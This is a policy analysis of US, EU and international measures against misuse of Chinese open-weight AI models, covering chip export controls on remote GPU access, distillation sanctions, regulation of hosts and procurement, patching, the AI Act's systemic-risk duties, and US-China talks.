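American export controls already restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. The rule of 19 November is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies. The rule also applies if the data centre's customers are foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies or come from other countries under an American arms embargo.

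"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, that many chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the amount of training at which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough chips for modest research, but not enough to train a model like Kimi K3 quickly. The rule counts sites together if they are linked closely enough to work as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between them.

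Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that chips sent there end up in China. American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Companies can comment on it until 19 January.

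This is probably the strongest measure now in force against future Chinese models. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to at least double if it loses all its Nvidia chips abroad. But the rule does not affect K3.1 Pro, and an attacker who rents the 24 processors needed to run Kimi K3 stays far below the limit.

Penalties for distillation would also act before a model is released. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the administration would work with American companies against "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy their models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026). A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would direct the government to identify and sanction companies that improperly query American models to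 reproduce their abilities, according to a summary by the website PixelMind AI. But by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any developer of open-weight models over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had meanwhile stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract its models' reasoning.

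Sanctions would hurt Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York and customers around the world, more than DeepSeek, which has much less that Washington could take away. Investigators would also have to show who was behind the proxy networks and fake accounts. Sanctions would slow a developer only to the extent that it depends on copying.

### Blacklists, hosts and purchasing

Companies need a licence to supply controlled American technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on Axios reporting, says the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025, and that listing them would effectively block American access to their technology. Z.ai's case suggests it wouldn't. The company has been on the list since January 2025, but Hugging Face could still download its GLM-5.2 model and use it to investigate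 a break-in. The list controls what people send to a company, and someone who downloads a free file sends the company almost nothing.

To stop downloads, the US government would need a different power. The Commerce Department can prohibit foreign technology that it considers a security risk, as it did with Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. It is unclear whether the department could also ban model weights, because the emergency law behind this power exempts "informational materials". American judges cited that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A ban that survived in court would mostly stop law-abiding companies, since criminals already have copies and could get more from abroad.

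Inference hosts are easier to regulate because a host has a business to protect and can keep logs. A government could make hosts liable for harm when they ignore obvious attacks. In June, the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2026) made a milder proposal, that the Commerce Department set best practices for security testing by cloud firms that run models from untrusted developers. Either measure could matter a good deal if many of the autumn's attackers reached DeepSeek's models through a hosted service, as the FBI's description suggests. But a host that fears lawsuits may also turn away honest security testers, and attackers can move to a host in another country.

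Governments could also require cloud firms that rent out bare processors to verify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed this for foreign customers in January 2024, but the proposal stalled. The new chip rule revives part of the idea, since data centre operators now need to know who ultimately owns their large customers. The rule doesn't require anyone to check a small customer who wants to run an agent.

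A government can most easily control its own purchasing. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, mainly because its app sends data to China. In October 2026 the American Department of Homeland Security said civilian agencies should remove DeepSeek's products. The House chairmen want to go further and keep all Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, as Smalley reports. The House China committee had already suggested a ban for agencies and contractors in April 2025, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. Such a ban covers downloaded copies, but only those that agencies and their suppliers run, and they have to find them first.

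### Knowing what is running

The White House and the Treasury have discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites whether they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Officials hope that publicity would discourage companies from using the models, without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. In mid-November it was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration.

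John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, called disclosure of Chinese AI use an important step, according to 商傳媒's *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026). Airbnb said that most of its AI relies on American models and that it uses open Chinese ones only through approved American providers. The Chinese embassy objected to politicizing trade and technology.

Customers would learn little about risk from a notice on a website, because "We use Qwen" could mean a self-hosted copy that summarises support calls or an agent with access to payment systems. The House chairmen's proposed AI bill of materials would be more useful because a buyer could act on it if researchers found a fault in a listed model. Neither measure would cover anyone who uses a model for crime.

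### Warnings and repairs

The longest part of the House recommendations covers threat information and defences. CNAS made more specific proposals in June. It wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. It also wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends American civilian networks, to issue alerts about these systems and set up a centre where companies can share information on AI threats.

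Assessing a model within 72 hours is ambitious but may be possible when the developer cooperates. The British and American institutes were able to publish their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before its weights came out because Moonshot was already hosting the model. The British assessment of K3.1 Pro came more than a month after the weights. Defenders can learn from early testing which skills to prepare for. CNAS rightly wants the testing to measure what a model can do as well as how far it trails American models.

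Faster patching best fits the problem because a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses. CISA can already order federal civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, usually within weeks. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report such flaws in their products within 24 hours, and from December 2027 it will also require them to provide security updates. Almost nobody opposes patching, but many organizations, especially hospitals and small water companies, lack the money and staff to do it, so governments might achieve more by paying for repairs than by adding rules.

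### American open models and the industry letters

The House chairmen also asked President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products (The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always put low initial cost ahead of security. If he is right, warnings will achieve little unless there is a cheap alternative.

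This policy would reduce dependence on China, but it could also make the control problem worse, which its supporters seldom mention. If federal money helped an American developer publish a model close to the frontier, attackers would get a model that capable sooner than they would from Moonshot or Z.ai.

Much of the American technology industry opposes broad restrictions. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a joint letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). OpenAI signed after publication, but Anthropic had not signed as of late July, according to 虎嗅网's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026).

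Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises the letter, whose signatories argue that open weights give users more control, make developers and cloud firms compete, and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they don't think prohibition is the right answer. They also want lawmakers to treat distillation as a normal technique and pursue only unlawful copying.

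Two days earlier, a trade group called the Little Tech Association published a letter from 179 start-ups that was more directly about Chinese models. It said that nearly half of the start-up products in its survey were built directly on them, and that a full ban would put many of these companies out of business.

The signatories have a strong commercial interest in keeping open-weight models available. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, Microsoft rents out servers, and the start-ups want cheap models. Their opposition to a ban is still reasonable, because a ban would hurt honest users much more than criminals. But in their letter, the large companies argue against "premature" restrictions, and most of the measures above are narrower than the ones they warn about. A company could sign the letter and still support procurement rules, customer checks or testing before release.

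### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act applies to a developer anywhere in the world that places a general-purpose model on the European market, and the European Commission counts publishing the weights for download as doing so. Developers of most open-source models have to respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, but they don't have to write full technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU.

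These exemptions don't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", whose abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per active weight for each token of text. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights per token, so it would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so the largest Chinese models are very probably above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

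The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model against attack, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. There appears to be no public case of the Commission using these powers against a Chinese developer.

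Alibaba runs data centres in Germany, so it would have good reason to cooperate. A company with no staff, property or paying customers in Europe could ignore a fine. It could also exclude Europe from its licence, as Tencent has done with some of its Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that builds a model with such a licence into a product takes on the developer's duties, including tests it may be poorly equipped to run.

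The Act also allows a "recall" to be ordered, but for published weights this would do little more than take down the official page. Developers that sign the voluntary code accompanying the Act don't have to meet the code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. There is little point in protecting a weaker model from theft, but this exemption means each strong release from China loosens the requirements on developers of closed models too.

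### Is American restraint pointless?

American companies restrain their strongest models by keeping the weights private, filtering requests, limiting access and sometimes delaying a release. Ion Stoica's doubt about limits on American developers is one version of a common argument that none of this does much good while Chinese companies publish comparable models. The argument depends on four premises:

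1. Chinese developers will soon match any American model, whatever American companies do.
2. They will publish the weights.
3. Attackers with those weights can do as much harm as they could with unrestricted access to the American model.
4. Restraint costs American companies money and part of their lead.

Recent experience supports the first premise. According to the House report, an American developer found in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model was about as good at building complete attacks as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro took about as long to match Mythos 5 in the British tests.

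Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the third applies only after the weights come out. Until then, attackers lack the model and defenders can repair their systems. Suppose that defenders fix a tenth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. After five months, 59% of them are still vulnerable, compared with all of them if attackers had got the model on the first day. If defenders fix a fifth each month, only 33% are left. (The rates are invented, but they show why faster patching and American restraint work better together than either does alone.)

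The first premise is also too strong if Chinese developers learn from American models. Suppose Moonshot needs nine months to develop some skill through its own research, but only five months after an American release if it can copy the model's answers. If the American company releases its model today, an open-weight equivalent appears in five months. If it waits two months, the equivalent appears in seven. Waiting more than four months adds no further delay, because Moonshot would develop the skill on its own in nine. Restraint would then delay the open-weight model too, up to a limit that depends on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation.

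The second premise is less certain than it was a year ago. Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed, MiniMax is testing M4 before it publishes the weights, and DeepSeek now has conditions for releasing its strongest models. Any of the three may still publish the weights.

The argument is stronger when applied to a pause in training. If American companies stopped for two months and Chinese progress didn't depend on them, a five-month lead would shrink to three, and defenders would have less warning of the next open-weight model. Keeping weights private and filtering requests don't shorten the lead in this way. The argument is also fairly persuasive for skills that open models already have. If a closed provider refuses tasks that GLM-5.3 will perform, it mostly inconveniences honest customers, though it may still catch a careless attacker through its logs.

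### Talks with China and the British proposal

Restraint by both the United States and China would avoid much of this problem, but their talks have not produced an agreement on it. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 25 September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mills (2026) reports that they made no binding agreement on AI but would discuss a way to notify each other of incidents (*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

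They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" but gives no details. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on advanced technology. These accounts are consistent if the guardrails are only a statement of intent.

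None of these accounts mentions published weights. Incident notification might help a little, for instance if one country warned the other that attackers were using a newly released model. An agreement to limit the release of weights would be harder to reach. Beijing would want something in return, probably looser chip controls, but Washington tightened those controls four days before the Shenzhen meeting, when it announced its new rule. American companies publish weights too, so Washington would have to accept limits on its own developers while Congress is considering how to encourage them.

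Britain is seeking agreement among a wider group of countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November, under which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It is still only a proposal, with no announced provision on published weights. Such a provision would fit most naturally under the independent checks, if countries required them before release. China belongs to the G20, so it could take part in the negotiations.
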